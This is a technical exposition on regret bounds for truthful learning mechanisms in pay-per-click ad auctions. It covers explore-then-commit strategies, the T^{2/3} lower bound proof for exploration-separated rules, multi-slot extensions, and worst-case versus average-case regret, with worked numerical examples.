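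Suppose there are a million rounds, two agents and M = 10,000 exploration rounds. In the first auction, both agents value a click at 1, and their CTRs are 0.50 and 0.49. Exploration shows the worse ad 5,000 times and loses 0.01 each time, for a total of 50. After 5,000 showings each, the better ad leads by 50 clicks on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is also about 50. The mechanism therefore commits to the worse ad with probability about 0.159, so the expected loss after exploration is 990,000 × 0.01 × 0.159, or about 1,570.

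This gap produces close to the largest expected regret for this M. If the second CTR were 0.48, the wrong agent would win only about 2% of the time, and the expected regret from commitment would be about 450. If it were 0.495, she would win about 31% of the time, but each mistake would add half as much regret per round as it does at the current gap, and the expected total would be about 1,530.

In the second auction the agents value a click at 1 and 1/2, and both CTRs are 1/2. Each showing of ad 2 loses 0.25, so exploration loses 5,000 × 0.25 = 1,250. Almost all of this loss is avoidable. Exploring for 200 rounds, with 100 showings of each ad, would lose only 25. Agent 2 would then win only if her ad got more than twice as many clicks as the other ad, which has a probability of a few in a million.

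| M | Regret with values 1 and 1, CTRs 0.50 and 0.49 | Regret with values 1 and 1/2, CTRs both 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,440 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 1,620 | 1,250 |
| 60,000 | 370 | 7,500 |

A seller who could choose M separately for each auction would explore about 300 times longer in the first than in the second. But the clicks look much the same in both during the first few hundred rounds. Only the bids distinguish the two auctions, and the mechanism must not use them to decide how long to explore.

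If the mechanism used bids to decide when to stop exploring, payments could depend on clicks it had not collected, as in Gonen and Pavlov's auction. A stopping rule based only on clicks would be allowed, but clicks alone are not enough to determine when exploration has gone on long enough, because the accuracy needed depends on the bids.

### What commitment costs when nobody can lie

Exploring for a fixed time is inefficient even when there are no bidders. An exercise in Slivkins's textbook is to prove that, with two arms, regret must be at least of order T^{2/3} in the worst case if the algorithm fixes its exploration in advance and ignores all later rewards. This is because the same M has to be used for both easy and hard problems.

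Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, separate the regret due to fixing the length of the test from the regret due to committing at the end of it. Their example is a company choosing between two layouts for its website. They model the rewards as normally distributed with variance 1 and means that differ by Δ, and they let the company end the test whenever the data justify it. For large T, the best achievable regret is (log T)/Δ multiplied by the following constants.

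| | Test of fixed length | Test that stops when the data are clear | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Δ unknown | No suitable length | 4 | 2 |

Committing doubles the regret even with the best stopping rule. In a test that shows both layouts equally often, both averages are uncertain. An algorithm such as UCB soon has so much data on the better layout that only the other average is uncertain, so it needs about half as many trials of the worse layout to rule it out. It can also switch layouts if the one it favors later performs worse. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates these lower bounds and explains why they require a restriction on how the test samples the arms. Without one, an index algorithm that never stopped testing would count as explore-then-commit, and committing would appear to add no regret.

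However, a factor of two does not change the rate. Garivier and colleagues propose a strategy that tests both options equally and commits after n trials of each if the averages differ by more than √(4 log(T/2n)/n). Its regret never exceeds 32√T + 2Δ. If the gap Δ is known, even a test of fixed length can keep regret below about 2.04√T + Δ. The increase from √T to T^{2/3} therefore comes from fixing the length of the test in advance without knowing the gap. In the auction, the gap is between v_1μ_1 and v_2μ_2, so both remedies would have to use the bids to set the length of the test.

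Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* that explore-then-commit is provably suboptimal, but they choose it because separate phases make it easier to compute prices and guarantee truthfulness. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) also uses the design, for a platform that buys from competing suppliers. The platform explores without regard to the suppliers' bids, freezes its estimates, and then buys on the basis of bids. This gives exact truthfulness with regret of order T^{2/3} up to logarithms, a worse rate than the paper obtains with UCB.

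### When the number of rounds is unknown

The formula for M requires T, which a seller such as a search platform may not know. The standard remedy is the doubling trick, which *Truth and Regret in Online Scheduling* (2017) describes for ordinary bandits. The seller guesses T and runs the mechanism. If the auction outlasts the guess, she doubles the guess and restarts the mechanism. Each run's regret bound is 2^{2/3} (about 1.6) times the previous run's, so the total regret is at most about 2.7 times the last run's bound. Bids still have no effect on the estimates, because the restart times are preset and each run uses only its own exploration rounds.

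Another approach is to spread exploration over the whole auction. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) describes an algorithm that, in round t, picks an arm at random with probability t^{−1/3} and otherwise plays the arm that looks best. By round T it has explored about 1.5 T^{2/3} times, or 15,000 times in a million rounds. Its regret is of order T^{2/3} up to logarithms, and its expected loss in a single round falls as t^{−1/3}. It doesn't need to know T in advance. The same schedule works in an auction if exploration rounds are free and the seller estimates CTRs from those rounds only.

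Some mechanisms alternate between the two phases instead. Kandasamy and colleagues follow each free exploration phase with a longer phase that uses the estimates. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) also alternates blocks of exploration and exploitation, with total exploration growing as t^{2/3}.

### Taking part only while the ads are free

Exploration has to be free, which follows from the payment formula. Gatti, Lazaric and colleagues (2014) explain in *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi–Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* that if the charge during exploration depended on bids, advertisers who knew the CTRs better than the seller could manipulate it. They also explain that a charge that ignored bids might exceed what an advertiser gains from the clicks, so she might refuse to take part.

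When agents can submit a new bid in every round, an advertiser who knows that the first 10,000 rounds are free can collect her share of the clicks and leave before the charges begin. Devanur and Kakade point out that the seller can prevent this by choosing the free rounds at random, so that an advertiser who wants the free showings has to keep bidding throughout.

Randomizing in this way does not affect the rate. If the M free rounds are spread evenly over the auction, the seller has seen only about Mt/T of them by round t, so her early estimates are poor. Adding up errors of order √(kT/(Mt)) over all rounds gives 2T√(k/M), twice the regret from commitment calculated earlier.

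### Pages with several slots

Devanur and Kakade note that the mechanism extends to several slots if the seller knows how quickly CTRs decline down the page. Gatti, Lazaric and Trovò (2012), in *A Truthful Learning Mechanism for Contextual Multi–Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities*, develop this extension for visitors who read from top to bottom and may stop at any point. An ad's CTR is the probability that a visitor reaches its slot multiplied by the ad's quality, which is the probability of a click once the visitor sees it. In the simplest version, the seller knows the probability that a visitor reaches each slot and must learn only the qualities.

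With s slots, each exploration round tests s ads at once. The seller divides each click by the probability that a visitor reaches that slot, so a click in a slot that half of visitors reach counts double. After exploration, she adds a margin of error to each ad's estimated quality and ranks the ads by this sum times the bid. She sets prices by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which charges each advertiser the value that the other advertisers lose because of that advertiser's participation.

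Regret from exploration is now up to sM, since every slot is free. Each ad gets sM/k showings, so errors after exploration add about sT√(k/(sM)). The two terms balance when M is of order k^{1/3}T^{2/3}/s^{1/3}, which gives regret of order s^{2/3}k^{1/3}T^{2/3}, up to logarithms and a factor that grows if few visitors reach the lowest slot. Having ten slots instead of one raises the bound by a factor of about 4.6 rather than ten, because the seller learns faster and can stop exploring sooner. The 2012 paper proves this bound for revenue, and the 2014 paper obtains the same rate for welfare.

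In simulations with up to 50 ads and 25 slots, Gatti and colleagues found that actual regret stayed at a constant fraction of the bound as T grew to 50,000, which supports the T^{2/3} rate. The fraction fell as they added slots, so the bound probably overstates how much extra slots increase regret. When the ad in one slot also affects whether visitors read on to the next, their bound grows in proportion to k instead of k^{1/3}, which they suspect is too pessimistic. Finding the best arrangement of ads can also become computationally intractable in that case.

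The multi-slot mechanism is truthful only on average over how far visitors read, although the 2014 paper describes it as truthful for every click realization. In the earlier example, three advertisers value a click at 200, 180 and 100 and compete for slots with CTRs of 0.5 and 0.4. Under VCG prices, the first advertiser pays 116 per click in the upper slot and would pay 100 in the lower one. Honest bidding gives her the upper slot and an expected gain of 0.5 × 84 = 42 per showing, against 0.4 × 100 = 40 in the lower slot. But in a click realization where every visitor who would click on her ad in the upper slot would also click on it in the lower one, she could underbid to take the lower slot and get the same clicks for 100 each instead of 116.

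To set these prices, the seller must also know how many visitors reach each slot. Gatti and colleagues find that if she has to learn this as well as the qualities, regret grows in proportion to T when the mechanism must be truthful for every click realization, but T^{2/3} up to logarithms is still possible when it need only be truthful in expectation.

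## Why can no deterministic truthful mechanism do better?

The round-robin mechanism uses little of the freedom that exploration separation allows. A seller could keep testing when the clicks are inconclusive, drop an ad that nobody clicks on, or spread the tests over the whole auction. After the tests, she could divide the remaining rounds among several ads instead of giving them all to one.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that if private values can be as large as v_max, every deterministic exploration-separated rule still has worst-case regret of at least order v_max k^{1/3}T^{2/3}. Round-robin exploration followed by commitment achieves regret of order (k log k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}, so it is optimal up to a constant for a fixed number of agents. In the proof below, v_max is 1.

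### Auctions that need different amounts of testing but look alike

The proof uses two kinds of auction. In a close auction, every agent values a click at 1. One ad has a CTR of 1/2 + ε, where ε = (k/T)^{1/3}, and the others have a CTR of 1/2. In a lopsided auction, every CTR is 1/2, but one agent values a click at 1 and the others value it at 1/2. With two agents, there are two auctions of each kind.

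| Auction | Values of agents 1 and 2 | CTRs of ads 1 and 2 | Loss from showing the wrong ad once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, ad 1 better | 1 and 1 | 1/2 + ε and 1/2 | ε |
| Close, ad 2 better | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 + ε | ε |
| Lopsided, ad 1 better | 1 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Lopsided, ad 2 better | 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 |

With a million rounds, ε is about 0.013, so a wrong choice adds about 20 times as much regret in a lopsided auction as in a close one. The clicks are nearly the same in all four auctions, because each ad is clicked with probability 1/2, except that in a close auction one ad's probability is slightly different. Only the bids distinguish the lopsided auctions from the close ones, and an exploration-separated rule can't use bids to decide how much to explore, so it has to explore about the same amount in all four.

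The ads in each lopsided auction must have different bids but equal CTRs, so that the clicks never justify an exploration-separated rule's stopping exploration. For his exercise on fixed-length exploration, Slivkins suggests two arms with mean rewards of 1 and 0, which works because an algorithm that ignores rewards while exploring will keep testing the useless arm. An exploration-separated rule can react to clicks, so it could stop exploring after a few rounds if one ad were always clicked and the other never were.

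### How much the clicks can reveal

To show that a small number of tests cannot identify the better ad in a close auction, Babaioff and colleagues use relative entropy. This is a measure from information theory of how easily data can distinguish one probability distribution, p, from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

When the data come from p, D(p‖q) is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the outcome is under p than under q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't a true distance, because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) can differ.

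By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under p and q differ by at most √(D(p‖q)/2). The relative entropy for a sequence of observations is the sum of each observation's expected contribution, given the observations before it. When p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε, one flip contributes −½ ln(1 − 4ε²). This is about 2ε² when ε is small, and less than 4ε² for any ε between 0 and 0.4.

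Suppose ε is 0.01. Each flip adds about 0.0002 to the KL divergence, so 2,500 flips add 0.5, and the probability of any event based on those flips differs by at most 50 percentage points between the two coins. A test that identifies either coin correctly 99% of the time needs a difference of 98 points, and therefore at least 9,600 flips.

In an auction, only some of the rounds count as flips. A round is bid-independent if, given the clicks so far, the same ad appears in it whatever the bids. Under exploration separation, every influential round is bid-independent, so clicks in all other rounds have no effect on later choices. Suppose a record lists the clicks from bid-independent rounds and leaves the others blank. The record and the bids together determine which ad appears in each round. The record alone determines whether the next round is bid-independent and, if it is, which ad appears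 in it.

Let N_i be the number of bid-independent rounds in which ad i appears. The distribution of N_i depends on the CTRs but not on the bids. Let E₀[N_i] be the expected value of N_i when every CTR is 1/2.

Compare the record when every CTR is 1/2 with the record when ad i's CTR is 1/2 + ε and the others are still 1/2. A blank contributes nothing to the relative entropy, because it is a blank in both cases. A test of some other ad also contributes nothing, because it is a fair coin flip in both cases. Each test of ad i contributes at most 4ε², so the relative entropy of the whole record is at most 4ε²E₀[N_i]. For fixed bids, raising ad i's CTR by ε therefore changes the probability that a given ad appears in a given round by at most

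√(½ · 4ε²E₀[N_i]) = ε√(2E₀[N_i]).

Babaioff and colleagues print this bound as order ε²E₀[N_i], without the square root, although the facts they list about relative entropy give the bound with the root. The omission does not affect the theorem, because the proof only needs the change in probability to be small whenever E₀[N_i] is a small multiple of 1/ε², and both expressions are small in that case.

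### The proof for two agents

With two agents, ε = (2/T)^{1/3}. We assume that T is at least 32, which keeps ε below 0.4. The proof has separate cases for rules that explore a lot and rules that explore little, divided at T^{2/3}/60 tests of an ad.

Suppose first that E₀[N₁] is greater than T^{2/3}/60, so the rule tests ad 1 often when both CTRs are 1/2. In the lopsided auction where ad 2 is better, both CTRs are also 1/2 and the different bids do not affect N₁, so the rule tests ad 1 just as often. Each test of ad 1 adds 1/4 to the regret, so the regret is more than T^{2/3}/240. If E₀[N₂] is greater than T^{2/3}/60, the same loss occurs in the other lopsided auction.

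Now suppose that neither average exceeds T^{2/3}/60. Raising one ad's CTR from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε then changes the probability of any choice in any round by at most

(2/T)^{1/3} · √(2T^{2/3}/60) ≈ 0.23,

which is less than 1/4. Let both agents bid 1 and let both CTRs be 1/2. In each round, at least one of the two ads appears with probability 1/2 or less. One ad must therefore be in this position in at least half of the rounds. Suppose it is ad 1, and raise its CTR by ε to give the close auction in which ad 1 is better. In each of those T/2 rounds, ad 1 still appears with probability below 3/4, so the rule shows the wrong ad with probability above 1/4 and loses more than ε/4 on average. Total regret is at least εT/8, or about 0.16 T^{2/3}.

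Every rule thus has a regret of at least T^{2/3}/240 in one of the four auctions. This completes the proof.

The bound becomes more informative if we set ε = ½T^{−1/3}, put the dividing line at ¼T^{2/3} tests, and use the more accurate figure of 2ε² for the relative entropy of each test. For large T, the same steps give a regret of about T^{2/3}/16 in either case, which is 625 in a million rounds. With 10,000 exploration rounds, the round-robin mechanism lost 1,620 in the close auction of the previous section and 1,250 in the lopsided one. These losses are two to three times the lower bound, so even the best exploration-separated rule could not do much better on problems of this kind.

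The two cases in the proof match the two sources of regret in explore-then-commit. With n tests, a rule may lose an amount of order n in a lopsided auction or T/√n in a close one, and choosing n of order T^{2/3} again minimizes the larger loss. UCB1 avoids this tradeoff because it uses the bids while it explores, so it can test the ad with the lower bid rarely in a lopsided auction and keep comparing the ads in a close one.

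### The proof for more agents

With three or more agents, the proof uses the total number of tests across all ads. Let N be the total number of bid-independent rounds, and let R = k^{1/3}T^{2/3}/400.

If E₀[N] exceeds R, some agent gets at most 1/k of the tests on average. In the lopsided auction where she has the higher value, at least two thirds of the tests go to other ads and lose 1/4 each, so regret is at least R/6.

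If E₀[N] is at most R, more than half of the agents get no more than 2R/k tests each on average. The proof needs one of these agents whose ad also misses out in many rounds. Let all bids be equal and all CTRs be 1/2, and call an agent good if her ad appears with probability at most 4/5 in more than a sixth of the rounds. If half of the agents or more were not good, each of their ads would appear with probability above 4/5 in at least five sixths of the rounds. Together they would take up more than

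(k/2) · (5T/6) · (4/5) = kT/3

rounds on average, which is at least T when k ≥ 3. This is impossible, so more than half of the agents are good. Some agent i must therefore be good and also have at most 2R/k tests.

Raising ad i's CTR to 1/2 + ε changes the probability of any choice by at most ε√(4R/k), which is 1/10. So in the close auction where ad i is the best, it appears with probability at most 9/10 in more than T/6 rounds. Each of these rounds adds at least ε/10 to the regret on average, so total regret is at least εT/60 = k^{1/3}T^{2/3}/60.

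The factor k^{1/3} arises because tests of one ad give no information about the others. With n tests divided among k ads, the smallest gap the rule can reliably detect is about √(k/n), as in the analysis of the round-robin mechanism.

### Which mechanisms the bound covers

The theorem is about exploration-separated rules, so it applies to truthful mechanisms only where truthfulness forces the rule to be exploration-separated, or at least to have a similar property. The table shows what is known about worst-case regret when payments are normalized and allocation rules are non-degenerate. As before, IIA means that a change in one agent's bid never moves a round from a second agent to a third.

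| Truthful mechanism | Worst-case regret, as a multiple of v_max, is at least of order |
|---|---|
| Two agents, deterministic, scale-free | T^{2/3} |
| k agents, deterministic, scale-free, IIA | k^{1/3}T^{2/3} |
| Two agents, or k agents with IIA, deterministic but not scale-free | T^{2/3}, if v_max is large enough |
| Random choice among exploration-separated rules | k^{1/3}T^{2/3} |
| Three or more agents, deterministic, without IIA | √(kT), as for any bandit algorithm |

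The same bounds apply if values can change over time and agents can submit a new bid in every round, because constant values are a special case that a truthful mechanism must also handle.

**Rules that are not scale-free.** The earlier two-agent example with a $10 threshold was truthful but not exploration-separated. But even in that example, when both bids are at least $10, the choice of ad in round 1 does not depend on the bids, and agent 1 cannot win that round however high it bids.

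Babaioff and colleagues prove that every rule covered by the third row of the table has a similar threshold, B. When every bid is at least B, each influential round has at least one agent whose ad cannot appear in it. This is true of any agent whose later allocation depends on a click on someone else's ad in that round. By weak separation, she cannot win the round by raising her own bid. If another agent raises their bid, pointwise monotonicity prevents that agent from losing the round to her, and IIA prevents a third agent from losing it to her.

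If v_max is at least 2B, the lopsided auctions can use the values v_max and v_max/2, which puts every bid above the threshold. Each influential round shuts out at least one agent, so some agent is shut out of at least 1/k of them on average. In the lopsided auction where she has the higher value, the rule loses v_max/4 in every round from which she is shut out. If there are few influential rounds, the argument about close auctions applies as before. The bound does not grow with k because this method can only guarantee that one agent is shut out of 1/k of the influential rounds.

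Because the threshold depends on the mechanism, the theorem doesn't rule out a mechanism that avoids scale-free allocation and achieves lower regret when all values are known to be below its threshold. Babaioff and colleagues describe the two-agent result as needing no assumptions, but it still needs this condition on v_max.

A seller might hope to avoid the worst case by choosing at random among several deterministic mechanisms. If each of them is truthful, the randomized mechanism is called universally truthful, and an agent should bid honestly even if she knows which deterministic mechanism the seller picked.

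A lower bound for each deterministic mechanism doesn't immediately give one for a random mixture of them, because the mechanisms may do badly in different auctions. In the previous section's example, exploring for 200 rounds did badly only in the close auction, and exploring for 60,000 rounds did badly only in the lopsided one. A seller who tosses a fair coin to choose between the two has an expected regret of about 2,400 in the close auction and 3,800 in the lopsided one. Always exploring for 10,000 rounds gives lower regret in both auctions.

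With two agents, the proof above implies the general result. Every exploration-separated rule loses at least T^{2/3}/240 in one of the four auctions, so its average loss over the four is at least T^{2/3}/960. The same bound holds for the average loss of a random mixture of such rules, so the mixture's expected regret is at least T^{2/3}/960 in at least one auction. With k agents there are 2k auctions, and dividing by 2k would make the bound too weak. Babaioff and colleagues avoid this by showing that the loss is large in a constant fraction of the auctions, not just in one.

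The result doesn't cover randomized mechanisms in which honesty is optimal only on average over the seller's coin tosses.

### Three or more agents without IIA

Later papers often cite the bound without its conditions. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) says regret of order T^{2/3} is unavoidable for any deterministic mechanism in which bidding honestly is optimal over the whole auction. *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) also states the bound for any truthful, deterministic mechanism, but then claims logarithmic regret for such a mechanism. For two agents and a scale-free rule, the theorem rules out logarithmic worst-case regret, so in that case the claim can hold only for a narrower measure of regret.

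With three or more agents, the lower bound is unproven unless the rule satisfies IIA. Without IIA, a truthful rule only has to be weakly separated, so the bids of agents whom a test does not influence can help decide whether the test takes place. In the earlier three-agent example, ad 3 appears in round 1 only if agent 1 bids no more than agent 2. The number of tests can therefore depend on the bids, and a rule might explore less in a lopsided auction than in a close one. The proof above assumes this cannot happen. Nobody has shown that a mechanism can achieve lower regret this way, but the only general lower bound for these rules is the ordinary √(kT).

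The two-agent lower bound extends to three agents if the following reduction preserves truthfulness. Suppose a truthful three-agent mechanism had regret below the two-agent lower bound. A seller with two advertisers could add a dummy agent who never gets a click, run the three-agent mechanism, and show one of the real ads whenever the mechanism picked the dummy. This could only reduce regret, because the dummy's rounds would otherwise be worth nothing. The resulting two-agent mechanism would have regret below the lower bound, which is a contradiction if that mechanism is truthful.

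But the new mechanism may not be truthful, as the earlier three-agent example shows when the dummy takes one of the three roles. Suppose the dummy gets both rounds if its bid is above agent 1's. Otherwise ad 2 appears in round 1, and ads 1 and 2 compete for round 2, with agent 2's bid halved if ad 2 got no click. Suitable payments make this rule truthful for three agents. Now suppose the seller shows ad 1 in the dummy's rounds. Agent 1's ad then appears in both rounds if she bids less than the dummy, but she loses round 1 to ad 2 if she bids more. Because raising her bid can lose her a round, no payments can make the mechanism truthful. Showing ad 2 in the dummy's rounds would avoid the problem in this example, but a similar fix may not exist for every three-agent mechanism.

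The two-agent proof assumes that an ad appears in every round, so that any round one agent loses goes to the other. The proof therefore doesn't cover a seller who can leave the slot empty when the mechanism picks the dummy. If it did, the two-agent lower bound would extend immediately to any larger number of agents. For example, a two-round rule that allows an empty slot might show ad 1 in both rounds if agent 1 bids more than agent 2. Otherwise, it shows ad 2 in round 1, then shows it again in round 2 if it got a click and leaves the slot empty if it did not.

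This rule is truthful if the winner pays the other agent's bid for each click. Agent 1 either wins both rounds or gets nothing, so her payment does not depend on whether anybody would have clicked on ad 2. Agent 2 gets the same clicks at every bid that wins, and the seller has seen all of them. The rule is deterministic and scale-free, yet it uses clicks from a round that it allocated using the bids. The two-agent characterization therefore fails when slots can be empty. An empty slot loses everything the best ad would have earned, so rules like this one may not reduce regret. However, the existing proof does not rule out that they could.

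*Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) proves a stronger negative result for a related problem, in which each advertiser reports a separate value per click for each of several ads and the seller may leave slots empty. If a deterministic mechanism is truthful for every click realization, its choice of ads essentially cannot depend on an advertiser's bids once the bids are large enough. For mechanisms that never leave a slot empty, this holds for bids of any size, even if the mechanism is randomized. With a single advertiser, such a mechanism does no better than picking one of her ads at random. This result does not settle the case of one ad per advertiser, because an advertiser with several values to report has many more ways to lie.

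Babaioff and colleagues list both problems as open in the 2013 version of their original paper, and nobody appears to have published a solution to either by late 2026. In the procurement model of *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, the buyer may choose no supplier, which is equivalent to an empty slot. That paper's lower bound applies only to mechanisms that calculate prices from a limited set of observations collected without regard to the bids. A truthful mechanism that used its data differently could still have lower regret.

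## How do worst-case, easy-case and average-case regret differ?

The T^{2/3} lower bound describes the hardest auction for each T. A seller may care more about auctions in which one ad is clearly better, or about the average over the auctions she expects to run. When one ad is clearly better, an ordinary bandit algorithm has regret of order log T, while a truthful mechanism with the best worst-case rate still has regret of order T^{2/3}. If close contests are rare, exploring for a fixed number of rounds and then committing gives average regret of only order √T.

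### Auctions with a clear winner

In a δ-gap instance, the best ad is worth more per showing than the second best by δ times the largest value of a click. The lopsided auctions of the previous section have a gap of 1/4. δ-gap instances are easy for ordinary algorithms such as UCB1, whose regret on them is of order (k/δ) log T. UCB1 also keeps worst-case regret to order √(kT log T), and it needs no advance information about which kind of auction it will run on.

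An exploration-separated rule can't have both low worst-case regret and low regret on easy instances. Babaioff and colleagues prove that if a deterministic rule of this kind has worst-case regret of order T^γ, for some γ below 1, then for any fixed δ up to 1/4, its regret on δ-gap instances is at least of order δT^λ for every λ below 2(1−γ).

A rule with worst-case regret of order T^γ must find the better ad whenever the gap is much larger than T^{γ−1}, since showing the wrong ad throughout would give regret above that order. Detecting a gap of ε takes about 1/ε² tests, so a gap near T^{γ−1} takes about T^{2(1−γ)} tests. Bids can't affect the number of tests, so the rule also runs them in easy auctions, where each test of the worse ad adds the gap δ to the regret.

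For the proof, let the largest value be 1, suppose that worst-case regret is at most CT^γ, and set ε = 3CT^{γ−1}. Consider two close auctions in which every agent values a click at 1. Ad 1 has a CTR of 1/2 + ε in the first auction, ad 2 has this CTR in the second, and all other CTRs are 1/2. Suppose that in each auction the better ad gets fewer than 1/(128ε²) bid-independent rounds on average. The relative-entropy bound then shows that raising the better ad's CTR from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε changes the probability of any choice in any round by less than

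ε√(2/(128ε²)) = 1/8.

The probability that ad 1 appears in a given round therefore differs by less than 1/4 between the two auctions. Let p be this probability in the first auction and q in the second. The first auction loses ε whenever ad 1 does not appear, and the second loses ε whenever it does. Together they lose ε(1 − p + q) per round, which is more than 3ε/4. One of them must then have regret above 3εT/8 = 9CT^γ/8, which contradicts the assumption. So in at least one of the auctions, the better ad gets at least 1/(128ε²) bid-independent rounds.

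Suppose this is ad 1 in the first auction. Keep the CTRs and change the values, so that agent 2 still values a click at 1 and everyone else values it at (1 − 2δ)/(1 + 2ε). Ad 2 is still worth 1/2 per showing, but ad 1 is now worth

(1/2 + ε)(1 − 2δ)/(1 + 2ε) = 1/2 − δ.

This is a δ-gap instance. The new bids don't change how often the rule tests ad 1, but each test now loses δ. Regret is therefore at least δ/(128ε²), which is a constant times δT^{2(1−γ)}. Babaioff and colleagues set ε = T^{−λ/2} instead, so their theorem covers only exponents below 2(1−γ).

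A mechanism with the best possible worst-case rate, γ = 2/3, has regret of order δT^{2/3} even when one ad is clearly better. If the seller accepts worst-case regret of order T^{3/4}, the bound for easy auctions falls to δ√T. With a worst-case rate of T^{9/10}, it falls to δT^{1/5}, which still eventually exceeds any multiple of log T.

Round-robin exploration achieves all of these combinations up to logarithms. With two agents and values of at most 1, the estimated difference between the ads has a standard deviation of at most about 1/√M after M exploration rounds. If the true difference is g, the mechanism commits to the wrong ad with probability about Φ(−g√M), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The expected loss after commitment is then about gTΦ(−g√M), which is largest when g is near 0.75/√M, where it is about 0.17T/√M. Exploring for T^{2(1−γ)} rounds therefore gives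 a commitment loss of order T^γ and an exploration loss of δT^{2(1−γ)}/2.

Over a million rounds, reducing M from 10,000 to 1,000 cuts the exploration loss in a lopsided auction from 1,250 to 125, but raises the largest commitment loss from 1,700 to 5,400.

### Averaging over auctions

Suppose the seller knows how values and CTRs are distributed across her auctions. She uses this distribution, called a prior, only to choose M, so honest bidding is still optimal for every click realization. Regret, however, is now averaged over the prior.

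With two agents, let g = v_1μ_1 − v_2μ_2 be the signed gap between the ads, and let f be its probability density under the prior. Suppose f is bounded and is continuous and positive at g = 0, where the ads tie. Exploration shows the worse ad M/2 times, so the average loss is M·E|g|/2.

The loss from commitment comes mostly from gaps of order 1/√M. If the gap is much larger, the mechanism almost never chooses the wrong ad, and if it is much smaller, the wrong choice costs little. The prior gives these intermediate gaps a total probability of order 1/√M, and each mistake costs order 1/√M per round, so the average loss per round is of order 1/M. More precisely, the average loss from commitment is about

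T ∫ |g| Φ(−|g|√M) f(g) dg ≈ (2f(0)T/M) ∫₀^∞ x Φ(−x) dx = f(0)T/(2M),

because the last integral equals 1/4. In the worst-case calculation the close gap occurs for certain, so the loss is of order T/√M instead of T/M.

Average regret is therefore about

M·E|g|/2 + f(0)T/(2M).

The best choice of M is √(f(0)T/E|g|), which gives an average regret of √(f(0)·E|g|·T). Both are of order √T.

For example, let T be a million and let g be uniform on [−1/2, 1/2]. Then f(0) = 1 and E|g| = 1/4, so average regret is about M/8 + T/(2M).

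| M | Average regret | Largest commitment loss | Exploration loss if the gap is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,060 | 7,600 | 125 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 3,800 | 500 |
| 7,700 | 1,030 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 1,300 | 1,700 | 2,500 |

A seller who wants the lowest average regret explores for 2,000 rounds, while one who wants to limit worst-case regret explores for about 7,700. The first seller has half the average regret of the second but twice the worst-case regret, and this difference grows with T. The seller who minimizes average regret explores for order √T rounds, which is the γ = 3/4 case of the previous calculation, and so has worst-case regret of order T^{3/4}.

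The √T rate depends on how rare near-ties are. Suppose the probability of a gap smaller than x is of order x^α for small x. The loss from commitment is of order T/M^{(1+α)/2}, and the best M gives average regret of order T^{2/(3+α)}. A density that is bounded and positive near ties corresponds to α = 1, which gives the √T rate. If α = 2, near-ties are rarer and the rate improves to T^{2/5}. As α approaches zero, near-ties become common and the rate approaches T^{2/3}. This could be the relevant case if competing advertisers sell much the same product to the same people.

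### Averages for ordinary algorithms

Ordinary bandit algorithms also have lower regret on average than in the worst case. According to *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues, 2023), Lai proved in 1987 that, for a fixed prior, the best achievable average regret grows as log² T times a constant that depends on the prior density at ties between arms.

One of the two logarithms is the usual one in the regret of an algorithm such as UCB1, which is about (log T)/g when the gap is g. The other comes from averaging 1/g over the prior. Gaps below about 1/√T add little to the average, and integrating 1/g from 1/√T up to a constant gives a factor of order log T.

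Lai's result holds only in the limit of large T. Atsidakou and colleagues prove upper bounds of order log² T for any finite T, both for UCB1 and for a version that uses the prior. They assume normally distributed rewards for their main results. In simulations with ten arms and 1,000 rounds, the version that used the prior had lower regret. But the advantage disappears from the leading term of their bounds as T grows, because the data eventually outweigh the prior.

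Ignoring constants, log² T is about 190 at a million rounds and 430 at a billion, while √T is 1,000 and about 31,600. Separating exploration from the use of bids therefore still raises average-case regret, even though both rates are lower than in the worst case.

A more flexible exploration-separated rule could do better if every agent had the same value. The clicks alone would then reveal the gap, so the rule could stop testing once they clearly favored one ad. Garivier and colleagues show that such a rule can keep regret to order log T/g with two options, which again averages to order log² T.

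When values vary, the clicks no longer reveal the gap, so the number of tests has to suit both close and lopsided auctions. If near-ties have a bounded, positive density for each pair of CTRs, the tradeoff between M and T/M is the same as before, and using clicks to decide when to stop testing should improve only the constant.

### Priors that change with T

A prior that changes with T can also give average regret of order T^{2/3}. One such prior makes the hard auctions from the lower-bound proof equally likely. With two agents, it puts half its probability on auctions with a gap of (2/T)^{1/3}, which is 0.0126 at a million rounds and 0.00126 at a billion.

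Under the uniform prior in the example, by contrast, the chance of a gap of 0.0126 or less is 2.5%, and the chance of 0.00126 or less is 0.25%. In the hard prior, the gap shrinks as T grows, but its probability stays at one half. If that gap is ε, the average commitment loss is about εTΦ(−ε√M)/2. This loss remains of order T^{2/3} until M is well above 1/ε², and that many exploration rounds also add regret of order T^{2/3} in the lopsided auctions.

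If the seller kept the four auctions used for T = 1,000,000 as T grew, the smallest gap would stay at 0.0126. Exploring for order log T rounds would then be enough, and average regret would be of order log T.

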